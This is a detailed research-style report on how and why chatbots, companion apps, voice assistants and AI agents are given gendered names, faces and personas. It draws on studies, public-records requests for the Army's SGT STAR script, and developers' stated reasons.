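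A count of names gives an app with few downloads as much weight as Character.AI. Of the eight gendered names that Brigham and colleagues found, only EVA AI Girlfriend was among the ten most reviewed apps. Deepsee.io found that the top ten companion apps on Google Play had about 44% of all downloads, and that 86% of the listings had 100,000 downloads or fewer.

Inside an app, the companion's gender often depends on the user. Seven of the 30 apps asked which gender the user wanted to talk to. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) tested five companion apps and recorded 24 cases of sexual or objectifying content in one of them, Linky, most of it about women. The researchers had registered as male and asked for female partners, so a user who asked for men could have seen very different content.

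The best-known companions from a major AI company came from xAI, which released them to paying Grok users on iPhones on 14 July 2025. The first two were Ani, a young woman drawn in the style of Japanese animation, and Rudi, a red panda. Valentine, a man, followed that summer. Brigham and colleagues found the feature on iPhones but not on Android when they chose their apps in late 2025, and *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* reports that xAI later removed it. These are only three characters, but xAI wrote them itself, and the only human character at launch was a woman.

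### AI agents for business

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks with several steps, such as booking a trip, often on instructions that people type into a chat window. For *The Hidden Gender Rules of AI Agents*, a post published by Park Rangers Capital in October 2025, the investor Erica Wenger looked at the latest 200 founders' pitch decks that the firm had reviewed. Among the teams that had given their agent a human name, 70% had chosen a man's name, 20% a woman's and 10% a neutral one. Articles sometimes repeat the figures for male and female names as if they covered all agents in startup pitches.

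Wenger does not say how many teams had a human-named agent, and the number could be far below 200. If it was 100, chance alone could move the 70% by about nine points either way. If it was 20, the finding would rest on 14 male names and four female ones, and the margin would be about 20 points. Wenger also gives no rule for sorting the names and began counting only after noticing the pattern, which makes it easier to see an ambiguous name as male. The sample also includes only decks that reached one small venture firm.

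The 70% is therefore weak evidence about AI agents in general. Wenger's examples are more interesting because the gender of the names varies by job. Harvey gives legal advice, Devin writes code, Michael analyses investments and Henry does the same for commercial property, while Clara schedules meetings, Phia shops, and Siena and Sierra handle customer support. Wenger picked these examples to illustrate the point, and Sierra is also the name of a mountain range, so they can't establish how common this pattern is. If it does hold, the male majority among agents is compatible with the female majority in the older directory, which was full of customer service chatbots.

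Salesforce's *Should You Give Your AI Agent a Human Name?* gives two more names from Engine, a business travel company. Eva, the customer support agent, is short for Engine Virtual Agent, and Mae, which helps employees, is short for Multi-purpose Admin Expert. The makers of Bella the sheepdog said their acronym was an accident, but a company can also choose the words to fit the name it wants. Engine may have done so with Mae, since "multi-purpose admin expert" is an unusual description. Salesforce names its own agents after their tasks.

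### Government chatbots

Albania's Diella is the most prominent government chatbot with a woman's face. The government introduced it in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where citizens apply for official documents. The name comes from the Albanian word for sun, and the avatar is a woman in traditional dress with the face of the actress Anila Bisha. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama made Diella a minister of state, responsible for public procurement. A month later he announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning assistants for his party's 83 members of parliament.

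Diella kept the same woman's face when Rama moved it from a clerk's job to a minister's. That doesn't fit the division by job in Wenger's examples, though Rama may have wanted to keep a character Albanians already knew.

Other governments have used both gendered and neutral names. Emma, which the US immigration service launched in 2015, has a woman's name and picture, while the British government calls its language-model assistant GOV.UK Chat. There seems to be no count of government chatbots, so it is unclear whether Diella, though famous, is typical.

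### Whether most chatbots are female

Taken literally, the claim that most chatbots are female is now almost certainly false. Character.AI alone had about 18 million characters, according to *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, or about 13,000 for every chatbot in the directory that Feine and colleagues studied. If the general sample is even roughly representative, men appear in most of those characters and women in fewer than one in five. The claim doesn't hold for conversations either, because the most used assistants have no gender in their name or icon.

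The evidence supports a narrower claim, that companies have usually chosen a woman when they give a customer-service chatbot a human persona or build an app around a single romantic partner. The evidence on romantic partners is recent but comes from app titles in English-language stores. For customer service, the only large counts predate ChatGPT, and the recent evidence consists of examples that writers picked because they fit the claim, such as Siena and Sierra in Wenger's post.

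## How chatbot characters are described and documented

Researchers can count how many chatbots have a woman's name, but they need other evidence to learn who chose the name and why. Companies provide some of it in web pages, guidelines, technical papers and instructions to language models. Researchers have to infer the rest from the characters themselves, and the earliest studies relied almost entirely on such inference.

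### Close readings of company characters

*Virtual Servants* (Gustavsson, 2005) profiled the "virtual employees" that companies had put on their websites to help customers. It examined who the characters were supposed to be, what they did and how they presented themselves. Most were human-like and female. Gustavsson concluded that companies had carried the gender stereotypes of ordinary customer service over to the internet, and called the choice of female images "unreflective". At the very least, Gustavsson argued, it symbolically reinforced the real division of work between women and men.

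Zdenek's 2007 study, which covered similar characters, drew on the vendors who sold them and on a list of 27 chatbots from an industry survey. Designers defended animated characters as more natural for users than pointing and clicking. Zdenek objected that the characters, mostly young women, followed familiar scripts about women's work, in which women serve others and have few other roles or personalities open to them. Zdenek also argued that the characters objectify women, because the software is a tool for reaching the user's goals, and giving it a woman's face makes the woman on the screen something to use.

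A close reader would notice details that a count of female chatbots misses, such as whether the bank's Sofia flirts or apologises for customers' mistakes. Close readings also preserve a record of characters that later disappear. Zdenek noted that the website of one vendor, Botizen, had already closed by February 2007.

Neither study can show how customers reacted to the characters, or whether another reader would have interpreted them in the same way. "Unreflective" is the hardest of Gustavsson's claims to support, because it describes what happened inside companies, while the evidence comes from their websites. A bank that argued about Sofia for a month could end up with the same character as a bank that accepted the vendor's stock picture. *Web Woman*, another study of these characters, asks whether they represent the companies, their designers or society's dreams, and says it cannot give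 a final answer.

### Lists of chatbots

Vendors' client lists contain much the same information as directories such as chatbots.org. In 2014 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reviewed the assistants that Next IT, a software company in Spokane, Washington, had built for its clients. The assistants included Ann at the insurer Aetna, Jenn at Alaska Airlines, Julie at Amtrak, Alex at United Airlines and Spike at Gonzaga University.

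Next IT sold both male and female characters, so its software did not dictate their gender. But the list does not show whether Alaska Airlines asked for a woman or Next IT suggested one. The list can also mislead readers. EFF jokingly calls Spike a "brother" of Next IT's other male character, but Spike is the name of Gonzaga's bulldog mascot, so the university may not have had a man in mind.

### Brand and editorial guidelines

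Large companies publish rules for outside developers and marketers who write about their products. The rules that researchers have studied most closely are for voice assistants. Abercrombie and colleagues compared the rules of Amazon, Apple and Google in April 2021 with the assistants' own answers and design:

| Assistant | Company's rule or statement | Answer when asked its gender | Design features that suggested a woman |
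|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Has a persona but no "gender identity" | "As an AI, I don't have a gender." | A common woman's name, and only a female voice |
| Google Assistant | Developers of add-ons should avoid gendering them | "I don't have a gender." | Female voice by default |
| Siri | Developers should not write "she", "him" or "her" | Genderless, "like cacti and certain species of fish" | A Scandinavian woman's name, and until 2021 a female default voice in 17 of 21 languages |

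Amazon's guideline appears to contradict itself. Amazon wrote that "Alexa isn't a person, but she has a persona", and in the same passage denied that Alexa had a gender identity. One could defend this by saying that a gender identity is a person's own sense of being a woman or a man, which software lacks, while "she" is just the usual pronoun for a female character. On that reading, the denial is true but irrelevant to the design, because customers encounter Alexa's name and voice, not an inner sense of gender.

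Apple's rule is stricter about wording, but it applies only to people who write for Apple's platform. Users on the Siri forum mostly did not follow it. Abercrombie and colleagues conclude that companies that design human-like, gendered assistants should not claim otherwise.

Google's public guideline advises avoiding gender, but its own designers had written Google Assistant as a young woman. Pradhan and Lazar summarise her backstory, which the press reported in 2018. She came from Colorado and was the youngest daughter of a research librarian and a physics professor. She had a history degree from Northwestern University, had won $100,000 on a children's edition of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and enjoyed kayaking. Google may have dropped the character by 2021, or it may have kept her as a private aid for the writers, since a shared backstory helps several people write lines that sound like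 one speaker. Either way, someone who read only the public guideline would not know that the designers had pictured a woman.

Other designers leave gender out of the persona. Pradhan and Lazar describe workshops in which practitioners designed personalities for healthcare chatbots. The practitioners decided to keep race, gender, economic level and politics abstract, but most of them made the chatbot "submissive", among other traits, and one explained that a supporter would be "very docile". Both traits are stereotypically associated with women, so a chatbot may not seem gender-neutral even if its persona document doesn't specify a gender.

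### A technical paper with a reason in it

In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018), the developers of XiaoIce, Microsoft's companion chatbot for China, give an unusually explicit reason for making it an 18-year-old girl. They collected conversations between millions of users and labelled each user as having a "desired" persona or not. Users whose messages contained swearing, bullying or inappropriate requests did not qualify. The developers write that most of the desired users were young women, and that they "therefore" made XiaoIce a young woman.

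One gap in the reasoning is that it leaves out the share of young women among all users. Without that figure, "most desired users are young women" means little. If young women made up 60% of all users in the data and 60% of the desired users, the statement would be true even though they behaved no better than anyone else.

Even if young women do write the politest messages, it does not follow that a chatbot should be presented as a young woman. The developers may reasonably have wanted XiaoIce to talk like the best-behaved people in the data, but a chatbot can be polite without being an 18-year-old girl. They also selected for the absence of abuse, which is not the same as being a good companion.

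Microsoft's developers measured XiaoIce's success by the average number of conversational turns in a session, which was 23. They could have tested their choice of gender by presenting the same chatbot to some users as a young man and comparing the averages, but they mention no such comparison in their explanation of the persona.

The paper came out in December 2018, more than four years after Microsoft launched XiaoIce in May 2014, so the developers may have revised their account to make it neater. The character's stated age has also varied. According to Nautilus' *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot*, a Chinese journalist interviewed XiaoIce in July 2014 as a 17-year-old girl. Microsoft may have let the character grow older or decided on a different age.

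The explanation also covers only the version on the Chinese messaging app WeChat. Microsoft released XiaoIce in five countries under different names, such as Rinna in Japan, and Zhou and colleagues say they designed different personas for different regions. They also planned to let other companies configure the persona. The description of XiaoIce as an 18-year-old girl therefore applies to only one of several characters.

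Despite these gaps, the paper is valuable because it gives enough detail for others to criticise it. Pradhan and Lazar found little research on how designers make these decisions, and few accounts of personas based on user data.

### System prompts

A chatbot built on a language model usually has a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer gives the model before the conversation starts. A bank's prompt might begin by telling the model that it is Sofia, a cheerful adviser. The prompt is a more exact record of the character than a brand guideline, because the software uses it. If the bank changes Sofia to David in the prompt, the chatbot will call itself David in the next conversation.

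Most companies keep their prompts private. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, and the early ones introduce the assistant by name and call it "it". In August 2025, xAI's website accidentally exposed the prompts behind several of Grok's personas. One of them cast Ani, an animated young woman, as the user's jealous girlfriend.

A prompt shows what the developer asked for but usually not why. It also leaves out the picture next to the chat window and any gender cues the model adds without being told to, such as the feminine verb form in the Pakistani menstrual health chatbot.

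### SGT STAR and the public-records route

Government chatbots can be documented more fully, because in many countries anyone can ask a public body for its files. The best-documented case is SGT STAR (short for "Strong, Trained And Ready"), which the US Army put on its recruiting website in August 2006. It answered typed questions in writing and with a recorded voice, and WNYC Studios' *The Army's Robot Recruiter* describes its computer-generated face as white and "30-something".

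In November 2013 EFF requested the chatbot's complete script under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that gives the public access to US government records. In March 2014 the U.S. Army (2014) released more than 840 answers by its own count, or 835 by EFF's. The script is 288 pages long. Most of it deals with pay, training and eligibility, but details about the chatbot's character are scattered through it.

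The Army's chatbot SGT STAR is 28 years old, 6 feet 1 inch tall and 189 pounds. He rebuilds vintage cars, likes the film *Patton* and owns a Rottweiler named Chomp. One of his scripted answers is "I am married, Mrs. STAR is my boss." The wife, the title "Mrs. STAR" and his male face make it clear that he is a man, so the script did not need to say so. The same script also has him answer that he is "an artificial intelligence agent".

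According to the script, SGT STAR was born in Spokane and went to Lewis and Clark High School there. Next IT, which built the chatbot, is based in Spokane, so somebody at the company probably wrote at least part of the life story. EFF also found that the developers' working name was "Sgt. Rock", the name of a soldier in American war comics. If they took the name from the comics, they had a man in mind before they settled on the final name.

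The files contain no explanation of why SGT STAR was a man. The Army told EFF that it had no user manual for the chatbot. It withheld the input patterns, the words and phrases that trigger each answer, because it considered them proprietary. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the line about Mrs. STAR answered a question about marriage, an attempt to flirt or both.

The Army also released no earlier versions of the script. EFF had asked for those in use on seven dates from 2007 to 2013, and the Army replied that the current script was a "living body" of content. In its *Freedom of Information Act Appeal* (2014), EFF objected that software developers normally keep old versions, and that the Army had publicly described monthly updates and "endless" focus group testing. Old versions would have settled small questions about the character. For example, Stars and Stripes' *Sgt. STAR, the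 Army's virtual recruiting virtuoso* reports that SGT STAR would tell users his wife "wears the pants". The Army may later have replaced that joke with the one about the boss, or the newspaper may have paraphrased it.

Press interviews with the officials in charge add a few details. Route Fifty's *'Star' power* (2007) reports that the Army first called SGT STAR a "virtual recruiter" but changed this to "guide" after focus group tests, so that users would not expect too much. One official said that SGT STAR appealed to the young men the Army wanted to recruit, and attributed this to their familiarity with video games. Nobody in the article explains why the guide was male. The Army may have thought the reason too obvious to discuss, since most soldiers were men.

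A request also has to reach the right office. MuckRock's *Sgt. Star* (2014) records a similar request to the Army's Recruiting Command, which had launched SGT STAR. The command replied that it had no such documents. By then, the Army's Marketing and Research Group was running the chatbot.

The name has outlasted the original program. In 2026 the Army was using an AI chatbot called Staff Sgt. Star to help recruiters with policies and procedures, and MeriTalk's *Army Recruiters Get Help From AI-Powered Chatbot* puts the number of authorised users at about 12,000. The U.S. Department of War refers to the new chatbot as "it", whereas Bock (2013), in *SGT STAR goes mobile*, an article for the Army's website, called the old one "he". The new chatbot's users are recruiters looking up regulations, who have less need of a character with a backstory like the original's, which included a wife and a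 dog.

Public-records laws cover public bodies, so they would not help someone learn about a bank's chatbot named Sofia. Even for a government chatbot, the agency can withhold part of the file if the vendor claims it contains trade secrets.

### Asking the chatbot

When no documentation is available, a researcher can question the chatbot itself. In *LGBTQ-AI?*, Edwards, Clark and Perrone (2021) interviewed five text chatbots about their gender and sexuality as if they were human participants. They prepared topics, such as how the chatbot identified itself and how it got on with others, and asked follow-up questions freely. They sorted the transcripts into six themes, including descriptions of identity, acceptance by peers, uncomfortable feelings and off-topic answers.

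The five chatbots worked in different ways, which matters for what their answers are evidence of:

| Chatbot | Where its replies came from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kuki | Rules written by one developer | "I don't want to talk about sex." |
| Cleverbot | Messages from earlier users | Gender identity: "Distracted for being focused on something else all the time" |
| BlenderBot | Language model | "male, female, and a little bit of both" |
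| GPT-2 | Language model | "very comfortable with the label 'trans masculine'" |
| GPT-3 | Language model | "I am agender." |

Only Kuki's answer is good evidence of a developer's decision, because a developer wrote the rules behind it. An earlier user typed Cleverbot's reply, probably about another subject. The three language models produced sentences that resembled the human writing in their training data. BlenderBot described parents who had not let it explore its sexuality. Facebook, which made BlenderBot, is very unlikely to have written these parents into a persona.

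Edwards and colleagues found that the chatbots contradicted themselves and went off topic in ways that people do not. They suggest that the user partly creates a chatbot's identity in any one conversation. If so, roughly a single interview with each chatbot, as in their study, cannot show what it would tell somebody else. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the same question many times and in different words.

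The study also predates ChatGPT, and companies now train their assistants to answer this question consistently. ChatGPT's description of itself as a language model without biological characteristics is therefore better evidence of a decision at OpenAI than GPT-3's answer of "agender" was in 2021.

Abercrombie and colleagues asked Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri the same 100 personal questions, such as "Do you have kids?" Two annotators judged whether each answer claimed feelings or activities unique to humans. They labelled 47% of Google Assistant's answers human-like, 22% of Alexa's and 12% of Siri's.

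Much of the gap between the assistants came from stock replies, such as saying they had no answer. Siri gave one to 63 of the 100 questions, Alexa to 43 and Google Assistant to eight. If none of those replies counted as human-like, the human-like share of the remaining answers would be 51% for Google Assistant, 39% for Alexa and 32% for Siri.

The wording of the answers showed little gender. The researchers measured how close the words were in meaning to a list of female words, such as "mother", and a list of male ones, such as "father", and found only a tiny difference for all three assistants. In a second comparison, the answers were slightly closer in style to the lines of female film characters than to those of male ones. With only 100 answers each, these tests could easily miss a weak pattern, but they suggest that users who called Alexa "she" were responding mainly to the name and the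 voice.

### A tool for choosing cues

Most chatbot developers do not read journals, so even a careful one may choose a woman's face without knowing what experiments have found. The findings are scattered across research articles that describe experiments but do not tell engineers what to do. In *Designing a Chatbot Social Cue Configuration System*, Feine, Morana and Maedche (2019) proposed software to help developers with social cues, which they take to include features such as a chatbot's apparent gender and age.

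Feine and colleagues' system converts such findings into recommendations that a computer can process. For example, an article might report that participants in a banking experiment rated a chatbot with a woman's picture as friendlier. The system would store the cue (a woman's picture), the effect (friendlier) and the setting (banking). An engineer at the bank considering a picture for Sofia could then see what effects researchers have found. Feine and colleagues set out two design principles for extracting and converting findings, and built prototypes.

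They evaluated the prototypes with a focus group and at two symposia for practitioners. Such an evaluation can show whether practitioners understand the tool and want one, but not whether they would choose better cues with it. Testing that would require comparing engineers who had the tool with engineers who did not.

Converting a finding into a recommendation can also remove its limits. "Forty students rated the woman's picture slightly higher on one scale" is a weak result, but it becomes "use a woman's picture to seem friendly". If many companies followed that recommendation, the tool would increase the number of female customer service chatbots. A finding also covers only the effects that the experimenters measured, and few companies would ask about effects on anyone but their own customers. But a tool like this could save the reason along with the choice. A bank that used it to pick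 cues could keep a file of the findings it relied on.

### What model documentation leaves out

The developers of large language models publish documentation, but it has no standard place to record a persona's gender. In 2019, Google researchers proposed the model card, a short document that gives a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. Model cards cover the gender of the people a model is used on, for instance in a test of whether a program recognises women's smiles as accurately as men's. The longer system cards that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now release with new models cover gender similarly, mainly through tests for biased answers about women and men.

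A chatbot's name and face can go undocumented partly because the company that documents the model may not be the one that chooses them. OpenAI, for example, documents its model, but a bank that uses the model later picks the name Sofia for its chatbot. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their key design choices and the reasons for them, but that duty covers the model and its training, not the name and face that a customer sees.

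Existing forms could hold the missing information. Gendered Innovations reports that the legal scholars Rachel Adams and Nóra Ni Loideain have proposed expanding the Data Protection Impact Assessment, which EU law requires organisations to write before they process personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. Some banks will need an assessment for their chatbot anyway, because it handles customers' accounts, and adding a page on the persona would take little extra work.

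For the bank's chatbot, the page might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Cues, with dates | Name "Sofia" and drawn portrait from 3 March; "she" on the help page from 10 March |
| Who chose them | Vendor's standard character, approved by the marketing team |
| Alternatives considered | "Account Help" with the bank's logo |
| Reason | The team expected customers to find a woman friendlier |
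| Evidence for the reason | None before launch; comparison with the logo planned for June |
| Instructions to the model | Every version of the system prompt |
| Answers about gender | Replies to "Are you a woman?", asked 100 times in each language |
| Changes | What changed, when, why and who approved it |

The entry for who chose the cues would directly test Gustavsson's word "unreflective". The word would be fair if most banks wrote "vendor's standard character" and left the alternatives blank, but not if they recorded a long discussion, even if they all chose Sofia.

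The bank should be able to enter "none" under evidence. If it may only give reasons backed by research, it will be tempted to find a study after making the choice, and such citations would be less informative than an honest guess. The bank should also fill in the page before the launch, because staff who explain a choice years later know how the chatbot turned out and may remember better reasons than the ones they had.

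## The reasons developers give

Few companies seem to keep a file like that, so most of the evidence about reasons comes from interviews, press statements and the advice that vendors give their clients. Much of it dates from 2016 and 2017, when start-ups were launching scripted chatbots on Slack and Facebook Messenger and journalists were asking why so many assistants were women. Developers and vendors gave six main reasons:

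| Reason | Example | Design |
|---|---|---|
| To make the software feel human | x.ai's scheduling assistant | Amy or Andrew, as the customer chose |
| To give customers what they prefer | Amazon's Alexa | Woman's voice |
| To suit the job | Microsoft's Cortana | Woman's voice |
| To suit the audience or brand | Poncho, a weather chatbot | Male cartoon cat |
| To avoid putting users off | Kip, an office shopping assistant | Penguin |
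| To avoid flirtation | Kasisto's banking chatbot KAI | No stated gender |

### Making it feel human

x.ai, a New York start-up, defended human names more openly than most. Its assistant, launched in 2014, arranged meetings by email, writing back and forth with everyone involved until they agreed on a time. Customers could have it as Amy Ingram or Andrew Ingram, both with the initials AI. "We decided to humanize our agent," the founder, Dennis Mortensen, told Mic in *Amy the Virtual Assistant Is So Human-Like, People Keep Asking It Out*. He hoped that customers would form an emotional connection with it.

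Mortensen also told Quartz that a company that avoids deciding how human to make its bot only passes the burden of choosing to the user. This is partly right, since people do assign genders to chatbots whose makers didn't give them one. But it doesn't show that the company should make the choice itself, and a company that worries about stereotypes might prefer to leave it to users.

A human-like bot does not strictly need a gender, but a human name usually gives it one. Joey Camire, a strategist at the design consultancy Sylvain Labs, made this point to the trade magazine The Drum, saying that familiar names come in two buckets, male and female (Lacy, 2017, *Genderless bots are the wave of the future*). A few names fall between them. For an experiment at Delft University of Technology, Jung (2022, *Ethics, Gender, and Agents*) ran about 170 supposedly neutral names through a service that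 guesses gender, and picked Jamie. The service rated its guess for Jamie 68% accurate, compared with 98% for Emma and 100% for Tom, so even Jamie leans one way.

x.ai tried to confine gender to the name. Mortensen told Quartz that the two women who designed the assistant's replies gave Amy and Andrew exactly the same phrases, and kept them neutral mainly by sticking to times and places. Customers quickly began to call the assistants "she" and "he" anyway.

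x.ai succeeded in making its scheduling assistant, Amy, feel human. Quartz's *‘You’re a real sweetheart’* reports that 11% of the meetings arranged during the test period involved at least one email that only thanked or praised the assistant. Some people sent Amy flowers or chocolates, although every email ended with a signature saying that Amy was artificially intelligent. The effect on the business is less clear. Mortensen said that the assistant cut the average time to set up a meeting from 2.2 days to 1.8, but that compares software with people. To test whether the human name helped, x.ai would have had to give some customers the same software under a name like Meeting Scheduler.

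Kasisto, another New York start-up, made the opposite claim. Its co-founder Dror Oren told Quartz that the best bots are not the ones closest to humans, and that Kasisto's own bots worked best when their personalities reflected that they were AI. Kasisto gave no figures for this either, and each company's claim favored the design of its own product.

### What customers are said to prefer

The best-known claim about customers' preferences for a text chatbot also comes from x.ai. Mortensen said that customers tended to pick an assistant of the opposite sex, with women choosing Andrew and men choosing Amy, though they sometimes switched. An analyst quoted in Lacy's article calls this a "clear user preference", but neither article includes the number of customers who chose each name.

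Mic reported in 2016 that most customers chose Amy, with Andrew catching up quickly. This is compatible with customers tending to choose an assistant of the opposite sex if most of x.ai's customers were men. For example, if 70 of every 100 customers were men, and 60% of each sex chose the assistant of the opposite sex, 42 men and 12 women would have chosen Amy, or 54 in total. Amy's lead would therefore not show that people in general want a female assistant. Also, only the customer whose calendar the assistant managed chose its name, and the other people in the email thread had no say.

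Larger companies cite tests of voices. An Amazon spokesperson told Lacy that the company had asked many customers, tested Alexa's voice with "large internal beta groups", and used the voice they chose. *Designing a chatbot* (Wong, 2017) reports that Amazon said it had tested both male and female voices. Microsoft told Lacy that existing research and its own had shown benefits in both female and male voices. It concluded that a female voice was the stronger choice for a "helpful, supportive, trustworthy assistant".

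In these statements, neither company says how many people took part, how many voices they heard or how close the result was. If listeners chose between six voices, the winner could have had only 25% of the votes. Listeners may also have chosen the winning speaker as much for her pace and accent as for her gender. "Internal" suggests that many of Amazon's testers were employees or people close to the company, who may not resemble its customers.

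Customers only read Sofia's replies, so even a well-run voice test provides little evidence about whether a bank should prefer the name Sofia to Account Help.

The spokesperson also compared Alexa with "a strong female colleague, family member or friend" and called it a "self-identified feminist". By 2021 Amazon was telling developers in its guidelines that Alexa had no gender identity. A company can therefore change its public explanation while keeping the product's name and voice.

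In *The Sound of Silence* (UXmatters, 2018), the designer Jay Amico writes that designers usually justify female voices by saying that users want to get information from a woman or hear women's voices more clearly. Amico thinks the data support neither claim. Other designers say that the client wanted a woman. Amico managed a designer who made a voice that was meant to be genderless, but the client kept referring to it as female. This single anecdote shows how a client's expectation could be presented to the public as customers' preference, since a manager at the bank approves a chatbot like Sofia, not the bank's customers.

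### Suiting the job

Microsoft said it started from the qualities it wanted in Cortana, such as being helpful and supportive, and then looked for a voice that people associated with them. Those qualities are close to the warmth that people stereotypically expect of women, so a company that starts from them will tend to make its assistant female, even if nobody on the team thinks that assistants ought to be women.

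A company can also split a single service between genders. Jung describes a Japanese stockbroking phone system that gave customers information in a recorded woman's voice and switched to a man's voice when they wanted to buy. According to Jung, people in Japan considered women better suited to researching and explaining shares, and men to handling the purchase. A bank could do the same with text chatbots by having one named Sofia explain an account and one named David approve the loan.

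Mortensen came close to giving this reason for an assistant. SiliconANGLE's *Trust a (digitized) woman to do all the hard work* (2016) reports that he told The Atlantic that people might "just take orders from a female voice better", but did not think the use of women's voices reflected any gender issue. These views are hard to reconcile, because being willing to take reminders from a woman but not a man would itself be an attitude about gender. No developer in these articles, including Mortensen, said they made an assistant female because secretaries are women.

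### Suiting the audience and the brand

Early vendors presented choosing a character as a marketing decision. In March 2011, Forrester's post *What Should A Virtual Agent Look Like?* collected advice for companies planning an avatar. Pam Kosta of the vendor VirtuOz said users should feel that the character is someone who can help them. Jennifer Snell of Next IT, which built SGT STAR, said consumers who dislike a character will not trust or use it. Another vendor, eGain, suggested modelling the avatar on the company's spokesperson in other media.

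Forrester's two examples were aimed at different audiences. SGT STAR was a three-dimensional animation for potential recruits aged 18 to 22. AT&T's Charlie looked warm and caring, with a vague age and ethnicity to appeal to more people. The same post includes gender, along with clothing and style, among the features that vary with local culture. Kosta described a female character who started out "more provocative" in one European country. When the client used her elsewhere, she dressed more conservatively but was still a woman.

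Some naming advice takes a gendered name for granted. UX Magazine recommended choosing a cultural identity for a chatbot, looking up the most popular baby names for its generation and picking one from roughly the top 20. Official tables usually list girls' and boys' names separately, so a developer following this method has to choose a gender first.

Some names come at least partly from wordplay on the brand. Lacy suggests that Bank of America's Erica comes from "America", that Domino's ordering assistant Dom comes from the company's name, and that 1-800-Flowers chose Gwyn because it stands for "Gifts When You Need". But "America" also contains "Eric", so the pun can't explain why the bank preferred a woman's name. Bank of America declined to comment.

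Wong reports that the makers of the weather chatbot Poncho wanted to reach younger internet users and thought of him as a character in a sitcom, or a friend who passes on the forecast. They made him a cartoon cat because a cat doesn't belong to any particular culture. They also made him male, but Wong doesn't say why. His writers avoided stereotypes of young men, such as greeting users with "bro" and talking about home brewing. The chief executive, Sam Mandel, said that Poncho reflected the progressive views of his audience on gender and sexuality.

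More recently, Salesforce has recommended considering a human name for an agent that serves consumers and a functional name for one that serves businesses. Citing an experiment, the company warns that a gendered name carries some risk, and it suggests names that refer to the product and only lightly to gender. Its examples include Olive, the cooking assistant of the kitchenware retailer Williams Sonoma, and Chip, which LIV Golf uses to support its commentators. English speakers will probably still take Olive for a woman and Chip for a man.

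The same article describes an informal naming process at Engine, the travel company. Several staff members, including the chief executive, meet to ask AI tools such as Claude and ChatGPT for ideas. The tools might suggest 20 names, and the group rejects them until it finds one it likes. Engine's Josh Stern says that a name helps customers recognise an agent and helps staff find it in reports. He does not explain why Eva, Mae and Cloe, the client operations agent, all have women's names. The AI tools may be part of the reason, since a language model asked to name a support agent could easily suggest mostly women's names.

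Designers can give a chatbot a job without a character. *You don't need a chatbot personality*, a 2025 post by the chatbot vendor boost.ai, recommends starting from a role, noting that a hundred librarians share a role but not a personality. This would avoid a backstory like SGT STAR's, though some job titles also lead people to picture a woman or a man.

### Not putting users off

Kip's makers tried to avoid giving their assistant a gender and found it harder than they expected. Kip helped teams buy office supplies through Slack and Facebook Messenger. Rachel Law, the co-founder and chief executive, told Wong that people used Kip for work, not for fun, and that "if we put a gender, we might alienate some people". The team decided on an animal and narrowed the choice to a bear, a penguin, a rabbit and a frog. Then they realised that most people think of bears as male and rabbits as female.

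They chose the penguin, gave it blue fur because blue is common in AI products, and added a hair clip as an accent. Some people thought a bow would be too girly. The company noted that the clip looked like a spot of colour on a phone. Users often assigned the penguin a gender anyway, but that doesn't necessarily defeat Law's purpose. If some users saw Kip as male and others as female, each may have been seeing the penguin they found easiest to work with. Law did not say whether users agreed on Kip's gender.

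Capital One, a large American bank, also avoided gender when it developed Eno, a chatbot that answers customers' text messages about their accounts. Ken Dodelin, a vice president, told Irrera of Reuters in 2017 that the bank had deliberately picked a gender-neutral name. In Capital One's *Bot AI*, a member of the design team says they gave Eno no race, age or gender to avoid triggering people's conscious or unconscious biases.

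Eno still had a character. According to Digiday's *‘We’ve trained our customers to be super rigid’*, a former Pixar film maker on the team developed its backstory and decided how it "views the world and itself". In *Even Bots Need to Build Character*, Hay says the bank did this because people will assign a character to objects anyway, so designers have a responsibility to plan for it. Mortensen started from much the same belief but concluded that x.ai should portray gender openly. The belief alone therefore can't explain why one company ended up with Amy and another with Eno.

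A designer can also choose an avatar that is neither a person nor an animal. F'xa, a chatbot that teaches people about bias in AI, has a blinking eye as its picture, according to It's Nice That. Feminist Internet, the design group that made it, gave it no gender, a playful tone and plenty of emojis. The vendor Noodle Factory warns in *How to Build Feminist Chatbot Designs* (2021) that careless designs reinforce stereotypes, and recommends the group's design tool.

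### Avoiding flirtation and abuse

Kasisto wanted KAI to keep conversations on money. The chatbot, launched in 2016 as MyKAI, answered questions such as how much a customer had spent on groceries. Oren told Wong that the company kept KAI's gender "relatively vague" to focus on what the bot did, and that it was not there to be a "flirty virtual buddy". When someone asked whether it was male or female, KAI replied that as a bot it was not human, but that it learned. Thinking of his daughters, Oren disliked the submissive behaviour of many female bots, though he had no objection to female bots themselves.

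He also said that Kasisto had hired a woman to help write the neutral character. She was very probably Jacqueline Feldman, who has published two essays about writing a chatbot around that time. Feldman does not name the company, but like Kasisto's bot, the one she describes ran on text message, Slack and Messenger, explained consumer finance terms, and had no gender.

If Feldman is the writer Oren describes, Feldman's essays give a second account of the same decision, with a different emphasis. In *The Dignified Bot*, published in The Paris Review in 2017, Feldman describes studying Siri and Alexa and finding them demure or disturbingly flirty, as if their designers missed the days of the all-female secretarial pool. Feldman decided that the bot would call itself "it" and have some dignity. *A Human Wrote this*, an essay from about 2021, presents "it" as Feldman's choice, made with the company's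 support. Oren describes a company that wanted a neutral bot and hired a writer to help create it. Both accounts could be true, since the company may have wanted something vague and let the writer decide what that meant.

The later essay also shows why a company might want such a story told. Feldman gave interviews for the company about the bot's feminist design and came to worry that this was a soft, "corporate" kind of feminism. A neutral bot was useful publicity in 2017. This does not make the reasons given for it false, but it made newspapers more likely to report them.

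Other companies stated their preferences only in private. At a later job interview, the interviewers asked whether Feldman would insist on genderless bots, because they would prefer theirs to be a woman, and showed a picture of a pretty blonde. Feldman also talked to a woman who ran a company and wanted to sell a "Perfect Boyfriend" bot, which seems never to have launched.

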